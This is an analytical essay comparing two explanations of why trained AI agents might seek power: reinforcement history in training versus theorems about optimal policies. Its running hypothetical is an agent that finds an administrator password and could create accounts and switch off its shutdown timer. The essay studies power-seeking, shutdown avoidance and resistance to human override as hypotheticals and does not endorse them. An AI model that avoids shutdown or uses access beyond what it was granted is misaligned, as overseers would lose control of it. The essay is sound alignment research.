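# Do trained AI agents seek power because it paid off in training? Reinforcement-history accounts and optimal-policy theorems compared

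## What the two views try to explain

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that acts over many steps without a person choosing each one. Power-seeking is behaviour by which an agent gains or keeps power, meaning the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, for example by having resources, access or open options. Researchers have two main explanations of why an agent might tend to seek power after training.

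A company sets an agent to move its customer database to new servers, which will take several hours. The company gives it an account that can only read the old database and write to the new one. Partway through, the agent finds an administrator's password in a configuration file. With the password, it could finish more of the job, but it could also create more accounts for itself and switch off the timer that will end its process at midnight. If nobody has told the agent whether to use such a password, will it log in?

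One answer is that the login would help with almost any goal the agent might have, including goals its developers never meant it to have, because an administrator can bring about far more outcomes than a restricted user can. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved related theorems showing that in many environments, most ways of scoring outcomes make it best to keep options open and avoid shutdown. The theorem-based view holds that these theorems, with one extra premise, predict what trained agents will do.

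The other answer, the reinforcement-history view, is that an agent's tendency to seek power depends on how often, and by how much, power-seeking raised its scores in training. Training strengthened whatever behavior led to high scores across many tasks. If the agent found stray passwords in those tasks and using them raised its score, it will probably log in now. If the graders marked such logins down, or if no task contained a stray password, there is much less reason to expect it to log in.

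The two views disagree about which facts a forecaster needs. If two agents with different training find the same file containing a password on the same server, their options are identical, so a forecaster who knows only the options has to give both the same odds of logging in. A forecaster who holds the reinforcement-history view would ask for the training logs first and might give the two agents very different odds. If the password opened the company's whole network instead of one machine, the theorem-based view would give a stronger case for expecting a given agent to log in. On the reinforcement-history view, the case would change only if training had tied reward to that kind of access.

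A combined view holds that training instils goals and a general ability to plan, and that planning then leads to power-seeking that nobody rewarded. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue for a version of this view in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. A comment under *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* describes the kind of training that would make this possibility most pressing, in which systems practise for a very long time on tasks scored by their outcomes, until they pursue specific outcomes in a wide variety of circumstances.

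### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The terms used in all of these positions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from scores given to its actions.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, including which tables the agent has copied, whether it has administrator's rights and whether its process is still running. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as copying a table or entering the password. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Modellers usually represent the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and a table of probabilities for what happens next. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A terminal state leads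 only back to itself, whatever the agent does, and modellers often represent shutdown as one.

In the basic model, the agent sees the whole state. The migration agent would see only a few files and command outputs at a time, which is one of several ways real tasks differ from the model.

A reward function assigns a number, the reward, to each state. Turner and colleagues begin with an MDP that has no reward function, so that they can hold the environment fixed and ask what would be best under different reward functions. The theorem-based view can therefore start without any knowledge of a particular agent, because the environment alone determines what the agent could do.

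The return is the sum of the rewards along a run, with later rewards counted for less. Each reward is multiplied by the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. An optimal policy earns the highest possible expected return (the return averaged over chance outcomes) for a given reward function.

Suppose the migration agent's reward function gives 1 for moving the database and 2 for moving both the database and a locked archive, all at the end. Without the password, the agent moves the database in five steps. If it logs in with the password, it moves both in eight. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward keeps 59 per cent of its value over five steps and 43 per cent over eight. The return is then 0.59 without the login and 0.86 with it, so the optimal policy logs in. At a discount factor of 0.5, the returns are about 0.03 and 0.008, so the optimal policy does not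 log in, because the larger reward loses too much value over the three extra steps. Logging in also stops being optimal at 0.9 if the reward function subtracts 1 for it on the first step, which brings the return to just below zero. The server is the same in every version. Which policy is optimal always depends on a reward function and a discount factor, even when a writer doesn't mention them.

The policy of an agent of this kind is stored in a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers arrive at the weights by training, so they cannot simply give the agent its optimal policy. In the set-up that Ngo and colleagues assume, developers first pretrain one large network on a mass of data, then fine-tune it with reinforcement learning on many computer-based tasks, using a reward function learned from human feedback, before people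 put the agent to use. Ngo and colleagues treat the clean separation of training from deployment as a simplification, since an agent could go on learning while it works. Where the separation holds, *Two notions of a goal* points out that learning from feedback ends at the training cut-off and the deployed agent only chooses actions, whereas people do both at once. The migration agent therefore gets no reward for anything it does on the company's server. If it logs in, the explanation has to lie in its situation and its trained weights.

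### The two roles of reward

The worked example used reward to rank policies from highest return to lowest. This ranking does not require an agent, and it covers policies that nobody has run and states that nobody has reached. The 2 points for the archive therefore count in full even if no agent ever opens it.

During training, reward also acts as a signal that changes the network. The agent attempts a task and receives a score, and the training algorithm shifts the weights so that the actions that led to a high score become more likely in similar situations (policy-gradient methods, a common family, do this directly). Only the rewards that the agent actually received have any effect. Suppose the agent runs ten thousand practice migrations under the reward function above and never tries a password it has found. Its policy is worse than the optimal one by the standard of that reward function,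 but no training signal has pushed it towards the better policy, because it never received the 2 points. If it had logged in by chance in a single run and collected them, that run would have made another login slightly more likely.

The theorems use reward to define which policies are optimal, while the reinforcement-history view is about how reward changes an agent during training. These two uses of reward can lead to the same policy in small problems, where some learning algorithms provably reach an optimal policy if they try every action in every state often enough. An agent that works on real servers can't meet that condition, because some actions would destroy the server. It tries only a small fraction of the possible actions, and which ones it tries depends partly on its habits from pretraining.

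How close large trained agents come to maximising reward is disputed. Turner, who co-wrote the paper on the power-seeking theorems, later argued that reward is not what trained agents optimise for. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern that reward is what they optimise for under a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Some of this disagreement may be about wording. A training procedure can search for policies that score well without producing a network that acts in order to score well. For example, a migration agent might log in as an administrator because administrator access has tended to go with finished jobs, yet have no representation of reward.

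### Instrumental convergence

The theorems build on an older, informal idea called instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that certain means, such as survival and resources, are useful for a very wide range of ends, so agents with quite different goals are likely to pursue the same means. An often repeated example goes back to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who imagined a machine that is told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, and turns the planet into computing hardware to do it. Similarly, in Atari games, staying alive helps both a player who wants to finish the game and one who only wants to explore. Other researchers, including Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, have suspected that the worry comes from attributing human drives to machines. Turner and colleagues set out to clarify this debate with mathematics.

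In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates two claims in Bostrom's statement. The first is that certain things would raise the chance of success for many goals. The second is that many intelligent agents would therefore be likely to pursue those things. The first can be true even if the second is false. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He adds that even the second claim leaves open how much power an agent would pursue. Nearly everyone pursues some money, but hardly anyone pursues control over all of humanity, and the gravest warnings about AI depend on agents seeking that much power.

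The bank example works because its author has many values that check one another. It is much weaker against an agent with a single goal and no competing values. For such an agent, "this would help" comes close to implying "the agent will do it". We cannot tell from the informal thesis which kind of agent training produces, and Thorstad notes that many arguments for the thesis assume agents that have goals and optimise for them.

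Even a single-minded agent would pass up some power, because gaining it can hinder the agent's goal more than help. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described a traveller who can teleport to every place on Earth except one, and who could take one step to get an upgrade that adds the missing place. For nearly every destination it is better to go there at once, so for most goals the optimal policy skips the upgrade. The theorems therefore state the conditions under which optimal policies do tend to seek power for most goals.

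### From a theorem to a trained agent

A power-seeking theorem has roughly this form: if an environment has certain features, then for most reward functions the optimal policy takes the action that leaves more options open. Turner and colleagues define "most" precisely by counting the ways of shuffling rewards among states, and they also define a measure of power, written POWER. These theorems are about optimal policies, but the migration agent is a network with particular weights, which may or may not behave like the optimal policy for any simple reward function. Predicting its behavior from the theorem requires an extra premise, called a bridging assumption. Without one, even a correct theorem gives a forecaster no reason to expect the login.

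Krakovna and Kramar (2023) write in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* that the result about most reward functions "does not immediately imply that a trained agent will seek power". They give two reasons. The agent may not learn to optimise the reward it was trained on, and the goals it does learn are not a random sample of all possible goals, because training shapes them to fit what people want. They make two main assumptions to connect the result to trained agents. The first is that the agent learns a goal, which they treat as equivalent to a reward function. The second is that training picks this goal at random, with equal chances, from all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

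The conclusion depends heavily on the second premise, that all reward functions compatible with the agent's training are equally likely. Suppose two thirds of those compatible with the migration agent's training would make the login optimal. Under this premise, the probability of a login is two thirds. But training may strongly favor goals such as "finish the assigned task with the access provided", which could bring the probability close to zero, or it may favor goals that make the login optimal, which could bring it close to one. The count of reward functions would be the same in each case. Krakovna and Kramar call both premises simplifying assumptions and ask for research on how likely they are to hold.

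Thorstad, writing as a critic, questions the same step. An agent acts on the values it has, so what it would do under a reshuffled version of them does not directly show how it will behave. He suggests that the most natural way to defend the inference is to claim that an agent content to be shut down could easily have turned out otherwise if its design or training environment had been slightly different. That claim is also a bridging assumption, and because it concerns how training works, further counting could not establish it.

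Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that many real tasks hide part of the state from the agent. They say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power, although they expect their key conclusions to carry over. On the AXRP podcast, Turner said that the paper alone should not significantly change people's estimates of the risk from real AI systems, partly because it relies on optimal policies.

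The reinforcement-history view needs its own premise about what a network carries over from its training situations to new ones. Ngo and colleagues retell an experiment in which agents earned reward for opening boxes, and each box used up a key. In training there were more boxes than keys, so picking up another key always helped. In the test there were more keys than boxes, and the agents kept collecting keys long after they had any use for them. The record of rewards fits that outcome in hindsight, since every key had led to a reward. But it would have fit an agent that stopped at the last box equally well, so someone who had read the record before the test could only have guessed which agent training had produced.

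## What the theorems about optimal policies prove

Turner and colleagues need an exact measure of how many options a state offers before they can show that most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

### Options, visits and POWER

The paper's running example is a world of eight states. From the start state, the agent can shut itself down, which puts it in the terminal state Off, or enter a room on the left or right. It cannot reverse this choice. The left room has an entrance and two further states, W and X. The agent can stay in W forever, but after one step in X it must return to W. The right room has an entrance and the states Y and Z, and the agent can stay in either.

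Each policy has a visit distribution, which lists how often the agent visits each state, with later visits counting for less. A visit after t steps counts as γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. At γ = 0.9, an agent that shuts down at once makes 1 visit to the start and 9 discounted visits to Off (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 and so on). An agent that goes left and stays in W makes 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the entrance and 8.1 to W. Both lists add up to 10, so choosing a policy means choosing how to divide ten discounted visits among the states. The return is each state's discounted visits times its reward, summed over all states. An agent in Off has only one possible division. An agent in Y can stay there, move to Z and stay there, or alternate between the two, although alternating is never the single best choice.

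POWER is an average, over many reward functions, of how well the agent could do from a given state s:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E stands for the average over a probability distribution of reward functions R, and V\*(s, γ) is the highest expected return the agent can get from s under R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot control that reward. The factor in front turns the discounted sum into an average per step, which keeps POWER from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

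Suppose that each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in Off collects Off's reward at every step, so the POWER of Off is the average of one random number, 1/2. An agent in Y can pick the better of Y and Z and stay there, so its POWER is the average of the larger of two random numbers, 2/3. An agent in W can also pick the better of two states for its next step, but if it picks X, it must return to W on the following step. Its POWER is a weighted average of 2/3 and 1/2, (2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ), which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. As γ approaches 0, only the next step matters, and W's POWER rises to 2/3, the same as Y's. The right room's advantage over the left one therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives to later steps.

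These figures hold for one distribution of rewards. If the distribution always gave a reward of 1 to Off and 0 to everything else, Off would have the highest POWER of any state. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a claim about options that does not depend on a convenient distribution.

### What "most reward functions" counts

The orbit of a reward function on the eight states is the set of all reward functions made by rearranging its eight values among the states. If the values all differ, the orbit has 40,320 members. In the paper's sense, going right is optimal "for most reward functions" compared with going left if, in every orbit, at least as many members make right strictly better as make left strictly better. The same definition works for any other pair of actions, for POWER, and for orbits of whole distributions.

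The proof pairs each reward function with a partner by swapping the left room's rewards with the right room's (W with Y, X with Z, and one entrance with the other). Whenever a reward function makes it better to go left, its partner makes it better to go right, because the right room allows every pattern of visits that the left room allows. The reverse does not always hold. Suppose Z has a reward of 1, W has 0.8 and every other state has 0. A patient agent goes right and stays in Z. After the swap, X has 1 and Y has 0.8. The agent could spend only every other step in X, for an average of 0.5, so it goes right again and stays in Y. Both partners therefore favor going right. Within any orbit, at least as many reward functions favor going right as favor going left.

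This claim is weaker than it may sound. An action's optimality probability is the chance that the action is optimal under a reward function picked at random from some distribution. With the uniform rewards above and γ approaching 1, integration gives about 47 per cent for going right, 29 per cent for going left and 24 per cent for shutting down. Going right is more likely to be optimal than either alternative, but there is still about a 53 per cent chance that it isn't optimal. With γ = 0 and the same rewards, the three actions are equally likely to be optimal, because only the reward one step ahead counts.

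### The main theorem and shutdown

The pairing argument works only if the two rooms match closely, and few environments have parts that do. The paper's main theorem covers many more environments, but only for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited run, which amounts to not discounting future reward. Such an agent's average reward depends on the long-run share of time it spends in each state. In the example, it could end up spending all its time in one of Off, W, Y or Z, or splitting its time equally between two states in the same room.

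The theorem compares two sets of long-run patterns. Suppose the larger set contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that swapping some of the states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger set. Suppose also that neither set shares any states with the other patterns that could be best for some reward function. Then, in every orbit, at least as many reward functions make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller one. If the larger set also has a pattern outside this copy that is the single best one for some reward function, then in at least one orbit, more reward functions favor the larger set than the smaller one.

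Avoiding shutdown follows as a special case. Off is a single long-run pattern, and the agent can't leave it. If the agent could stay forever in at least two other states, most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than Off, and so to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. Being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore make it optimal to avoid immediate death, even though most of them don't resemble the game's own score.

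A simple case shows how strong the tendency can be. Suppose an agent that does not discount future rewards can reach one shutdown state and n other states where it could stay for good, and no other state is worth staying in. If the rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(n + 1). That is 50 per cent with one alternative, 10 per cent with nine and 1 per cent with ninety-nine. The shape of the distribution does not matter, because it is the same for every end state.

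The theorem's separation condition matters because an action that leads to more POWER is not always more likely to be optimal. In one of the paper's examples, one move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with 2/3, but the move to the higher-POWER state is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. Every end state that the agent can reach from the lower-POWER state can also be reached from the higher-POWER one, so for two thirds of the reward functions the higher-POWER state is a detour. The theorem's conclusion is safest when a choice commits the agent to one of two separate futures.

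### What goes into the result

To apply the theorem to the migration agent, a forecaster needs a map of which states lead to which others, a list of the states the agent could remain in, and a discount factor at or very near 1. If the administrator's password lets the agent switch off the midnight timer and reach nine lasting end states, and the rewards are independent and identically distributed, then letting the timer run is optimal with probability 1/10. The proof uses no training data, learning algorithm or network, so the figure is the same whatever the agent's graders rewarded.

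The theorem also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy has you pick the winning lottery ticket, but nobody would conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they adjust POWER to count only the policies that an agent knows how to find. In their example, an agent could in principle reach five end states, but two of them each require one particular action out of an astronomically large number. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, the agent's adjusted POWER is 1/2 while it acts at random, 3/4 once it can steer to the three easy end states, and 5/6 once it can reach all five. A less capable agent may also gain more adjusted POWER by moving away from the hard-to-find options. Later work replaces optimality with retargetability, a weaker condition that some learning systems also meet,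 and Turner has since rejected this way of predicting what trained agents do.

The proof doesn't cover resource accumulation either. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to conjecture that very patient optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They say they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking takes power away from others.

### From the count to likely agents

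Thorstad objects that the argument for catastrophe needs the premise that agents are likely to have harmful plans, which the theorem does not show. The theorem suggests instead that an agent with harmful plans would resist being switched off. An agent with high POWER is in a good position to achieve its goals, and those goals might be to benefit humanity or save the whales.

Defenders can answer part of this. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes a group ordering pizza in which everyone would give way to anyone else's suggestion, so each person has complete power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. But if people want different things and refuse to give way, one person can get their way only if the others can't stop them, so power becomes at least partly a contest. This makes the step from options to conflict plausible for agents whose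 goals clash with ours, but leaves open how far such agents would go. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare them to nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily obliterate every competitor, since they may care at least a little about their competitors' people.

In his second objection, which is about counting states, Thorstad replaces Off with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. He calls the network Dreamland and suggests that the agent could spend its time there counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of each room, and the theorems then favor Dreamland over either room. In the simple case, with 9 ordinary end states and 991 in Dreamland, the chance that an ordinary one has the highest reward is below 1 per cent. A believer in the theorems could accept this, which would give developers an easy way to make agents retire, or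 could reply that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. Thorstad has some sympathy for that reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can predict what an agent will do from the number of states.

I think this is the most damaging objection to the bare count, because somebody has to decide what counts as a separate state.

 The migration agent has nine lasting end states or nine million, depending on how finely the modeller describes the contents of a server.

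A defender can still support the conclusion about shutdown in one common situation. Tarsney compares positions by which outcomes they make available, without relabelling any states. A surviving agent can often do nothing and thereby bring about whatever would have followed its shutdown, so survival leaves open every outcome that shutdown does, and usually more. The same reasoning applies to Dreamland, however many states it has, if the agent can stay outside today and enter tomorrow. It fails if the agent can choose only once, as in Thorstad's example, or if the agent loses something by waiting.

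The earlier objection about reshuffled values bears most directly on forecasting. To illustrate, Thorstad imagines that he can help an old lady across the street or rob her, and that he values these outcomes at 1 and −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. If he adds blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three quarters of the permutations of these values make some crime his best choice. Listing more crimes would raise that share, but it would not make him any more likely to be a criminal, because his values were not assigned by shuffling.

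Turner and colleagues anticipate this. They note that counting every member of an orbit equally is a choice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to specify one that does not reward harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but it is another bridging assumption. In the simple case with ninety-nine alternatives, the odds against shutdown are 99 to 1 if all permutations are equally likely. If training made each permutation that favors shutdown 99 times as likely as each of the others, the odds would be even. At 891 times, shutdown would be optimal with 90 per cent probability. A forecaster cannot determine from the proof whether training supplies a factor of 2 or a factor of a million.

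### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what would follow if a superintelligent agent named Sia had random goals. Sia's desires assign a number to each complete way the world could turn out, including which choice Sia made. The numbers are random and independent, with the same average for every world and no bias towards high or low values.

In a one-off choice between two acts, such desires are equally likely to favor either. Sia might want to calculate digits of pi and be able to pause and turn humanity's atoms into something more useful, but she might prefer not to interrupt the calculation. Models that assign value only to end results leave out this kind of preference, which Gallow argues real agents could well have.

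With three or more acts to choose from, there is a bias towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of a gamble is an average over several worlds, so it tends to fall near the middle of the range, while the value of a guaranteed outcome can fall anywhere. Guaranteed outcomes are therefore more often the best option, and also more often the worst. In one illustration, the three acts have chances of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being the best. Gallow doubts that this helps the case for power-seeking, because an agent that makes itself smarter can't be sure what it will choose afterwards.

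A second bias is much closer to the theorems. Each day, Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next one. Sia will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize has to beat every later one. With ten prizes and identically distributed desires, the chance that Sia takes the first is 1/10, the same as the chance of shutdown with nine alternatives. So Gallow, a critic, finds the effect that Turner and colleagues proved. In many decisions, he also finds a bias towards keeping one's present desires, though *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

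Gallow disputes that a bias towards choices amounts to a bias towards survival or control. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If Sia survives, the same choice comes up again. When Sia commits to a complete plan in advance, playing is much more likely than taking the safe option, all else equal, because many more plans begin by playing. Getting rid of humanity might also leave Sia with fewer choices, since other thinking agents keep forcing new decisions. A more likely choice may still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

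Gallow also warns that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without sacrifice, it is obviously useful. Tarsney replies that a simple result can still have consequences, because an agent will accept at least a small sacrifice or risk to reach a position that improves its prospects whatever its goals are. He adds that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. That is a fair answer to anyone reassured by "no better than even odds", but it assumes the random goals that Gallow granted only for the sake of argument.

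*The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid relying on random goals. It argues from premises about an agent's persistence that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to the agent whatever its goal. If those premises hold, Gallow's doubts about how to choose a distribution over goals no longer apply. But the paper concedes that the size of the disadvantage is an open question. A forecaster needs to know the size, because an agent can regard human override as a disadvantage and still have stronger reasons to accept it.

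### When power is nearly absolute

Tarsney looks for the part of the thesis that remains true under fewer assumptions. He drops the discounted sum of rewards and lets an agent's goals be any assignment of numbers to final outcomes, representing how strongly it prefers each one. He models ignorance about those goals by assuming that every permutation of the numbers across outcomes is equally likely, that no assignment is ruled out, and that the agent is not indifferent to everything.

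An agent then has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery assigns a probability to each outcome. If the first position offers every lottery the second does and others too, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, a random agent is almost certain to choose it. Real choices are seldom like this, because most actions open some possibilities and close others.

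Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions, by number of options or any other measure of power, can predict which position a random agent will prefer without an assumption about what kind of goals it is likely to have. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome, with the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 3/12, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with nine outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, gets 1 from the first position and about 0.92 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and nine worth 0, gets about 0.11 from the first and 0.25 from the second. Both agents want power, but they prefer different positions.

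The problem shrinks as an agent's power approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind could do better than absolute power, whether it is easy or hard to please. Tarsney therefore finds the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than for agents in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and closes off some attractive options.

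Even then, much depends on what the agent stands to lose. Suppose a successful bid for absolute power brings its best outcome, worth 1, and a failed bid brings its worst, worth 0. If its prospects without the bid are worth 0.95, it should try only if the chance of success is above 95 per cent, but if they are worth 0.1, the chance need only be above 10 per cent. A defender can use this to explain why the gravest warnings concern superhuman systems, whose chance of success might be high. It is much less useful for explaining the migration agent, whose password opens one company's machine and whose login could get it shut down sooner.

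Tarsney also considers agents that simply dislike seeking power, perhaps strongly enough to pass up any benefit. He suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction, so random agents may still tend to seek power on balance. He does not claim that real agents' goals are random or close to random. Developers who have graded an agent on thousands of tasks know a good deal about what they rewarded, so they have no reason to treat aversion and attraction as equally likely.

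## Extending the theorems to agents that learn

Two later papers tried to extend the theorems to trained agents. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the requirement that the agent be optimal. Krakovna and Kramar kept that requirement but applied it to the goal an agent has learned instead of the reward function its developers wrote.

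### Retargetability

Suppose Pac-Man has a ghost on his left and can reach a cherry or an apple by going right. Death, the cherry and the apple are the only final outcomes, and they are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. An agent that always takes the most valuable outcome dies in the two orders that give death the 10 and survives in the other four. In either of those two orders, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives an order in which the agent survives.

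This argument depends on the agent's choice changing when values are reassigned among outcomes, not on the agent choosing well. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability. Let A be one set of outcomes (here, death) and B another (the two fruits), and let θ stand for the agent's parameters, such as the values it gives to outcomes. A setting of θ favors A if it makes the agent more likely to pick from A than from B. The agent is retargetable n times over from A to B if n different permutations each turn every setting that favors A into one that favors B, and no two of these permutations ever produce the same setting. Each setting that favors A therefore has n settings of its own that favor B, so in every orbit at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A.

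One procedure that meets the condition without optimising is satisficing, which means picking at random among the outcomes that are good enough. Suppose the threshold is 3. If death is worth 0, only the fruits are good enough, and the agent always survives. If death is worth 10 or 5, one fruit is also good enough, and the agent dies half the time. Survival is therefore more likely than death in two of the six orders and equally likely in the other four, and death is never more likely. (A caption in Turner and Tadepalli's appendix gives the share that strictly favors survival as two thirds, but the figures above it show one third, with ties in the rest.)

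Averaged over the six orders, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time. So do agents that take the best outcome, take the worst, or ignore the values and pick at random. Any procedure that chooses only by the values picks each of the three outcomes equally often across the six orders, and Pac-Man survives in two of the three. The result covers so many procedures because the average depends on how many of the three outcomes leave Pac-Man alive, not on the agent's skill.

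Turner and Tadepalli prove the general version for any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. They also prove a conjecture from the earlier paper on optimal policies, roughly that if going right opens 500 times as many options as going left, then going right is better for at least 500 times as many reward functions as going left. The theorem does not apply to an agent that walks into the ghost whatever its parameters are, because that agent is not retargetable.

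### From decision procedures to training

Turner and Tadepalli extend the theorems to learned policies by applying the definition of retargetability to the training process. The parameter is now the developers' reward function, which training turns into a policy. The process is retargetable if permuting the rewards before training can produce a policy that makes a different choice.

Turner and Tadepalli use the example of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player has five possible first moves: up, down, left, right and jump. A simple learner gets a reward that depends on its first move. It usually repeats the best move it has found and sometimes tries one at random. After a fixed number of trials, it settles on the move with the highest estimated reward. It may never have tried the best move, so the policy it learns may not be optimal. They prove that this learner is still retargetable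 four times over from "down" to the other moves, so in every orbit, at least four times as many reward functions favor learning one of the other moves as favor learning "down".

If every first move except "down" kills the player, the learner would tend to learn a fatal move under most reward functions on moves. An agent that optimises its final outcome would go down under most reward functions on outcomes, because a living player can reach more of them. The same counting argument can therefore predict death or survival, depending on whether rewards attach to moves or to outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli draw this distinction, and consider retargetability over moves less worrying and less useful than retargetability over final outcomes.

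They then ask whether a trained agent will leave the first room if its reward depends on the items it holds at the end. The deep Q-network, an algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to learn to leave the room, so no choice of item rewards could retarget it. A better explorer could reach the next three rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room, which has only a key, the key must be worth more to it than the sword, and swapping the two values would make it leave to get the sword.

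The weaker algorithm fails because, as Turner and Tadepalli note, if the agent never finds its way out of the room, no reward from outside can affect what it learns. Someone who holds the reinforcement-history view would give the same explanation.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that more impressive algorithms tend to be more retargetable, and that different reward settings would train different internal goals into an advanced agent. If both are right, the paper's theory predicts that advanced reinforcement learning will produce power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function. The paper leaves open how to apply its main theorem to partially observed environments with infinitely many states, which would be a better model of a company's servers.

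To check the condition for the migration agent, its developers would have to permute the rewards and retrain it. A network with strong tendencies from pretraining might leave the password alone under nearly every permutation, or use it under nearly every one. In the first case, training would not be retargetable towards the login. In the second, the agent would log in, but the number of options the password opens would not explain why.

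Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices designers will make, and that a result that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgment. He also points out that the paper he is criticizing, like Krakovna and Kramar's, most directly supports a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown, which is different from a tendency to pursue power. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer the objection about designers, because they count only goals that fit the agent's training.

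### Goals that fit the training record

Krakovna and Kramar divide states into those the agent visited during training and those it did not. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's behavior in the visited states is optimal. For instance, if an agent learned the game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the far end, the set includes reward functions for reaching the coin and others for reaching the end of the level. They then ask what share of the reward functions in the set would make the agent avoid shutdown in a new state.

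In the new state, one action always leads to shutdown. The agent collects the shutdown state's reward once, whereas in the theorems of Turner and colleagues an agent that shuts down collects the reward of Off at every later step. No reward is negative, and the agent cannot get from the new state to any state it visited in training.

The proof begins with the rewards of the unvisited states. The agent never received these rewards, so the training record does not constrain them, and rearranging them turns one training-compatible goal into another. This step needs a qualification that the paper does not state. Suppose the agent could have moved from a training state to an unvisited state but did something else. A reward function that gives the unvisited state an enormous reward would make that choice suboptimal, so it would not be training-compatible. The step holds if the agent could not reach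 the unvisited states during training, or if optimality in training is judged only by the rewards that the agent received.

Recurrent states are those the agent can keep returning to. Let V be the expected number of discounted visits to a recurrent state when the agent goes there and keeps returning, with a visit at step t counting as γ^(t−1). If the agent can enter the state on the next step and stay, V is 10 at γ = 0.9. If the state is thirty steps away, V is about 0.47 at γ = 0.9 and about 75 at γ = 0.99. V grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so it exceeds 1 for any reachable recurrent state once γ is high enough.

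Now suppose that some training-compatible goal makes shutdown strictly better than every alternative. Write r(off) for the reward of the shutdown state and r(rec) for the reward of a recurrent state with V above 1. Shutting down returns γ × r(off). Going to the recurrent state and revisiting it returns at least γ × V × r(rec), because no state on the way can have a negative reward. Shutdown is strictly better, so

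r(off) > V × r(rec) ≥ r(rec).

After the two rewards are swapped, shutting down returns γ × r(rec), and revisiting the recurrent state returns at least γ × V × r(off), which is more. The new goal makes it optimal to avoid shutdown, and it still fits the training record because the agent visited neither state in training. For example, if V is 10 and the original rewards are r(off) = 20 and r(rec) = 1, shutdown is worth 20γ before the swap and the recurrent state is worth 10γ. After the swap, shutdown is worth γ and the recurrent state is worth 200γ.

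If n recurrent states have V above 1, every goal that favors shutdown yields n goals that favor avoiding it, one for each swap. No goal appears twice in this count, because the old shutdown reward was larger than the reward of any of the n states and each swap moves it to a different one. So within each orbit, the goals that favor avoiding shutdown outnumber those that favor shutdown by at least n to 1. Of the goals with a strict preference, at least n/(n + 1) favor avoiding shutdown.

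With n = 1, the fraction is at least half, so the theorem guarantees no more than even odds. With n = 9, it is at least nine tenths. Krakovna and Kramar state the fraction for the whole goal set, but the count excludes indifferent goals, such as one that gives every new state a reward of 0.

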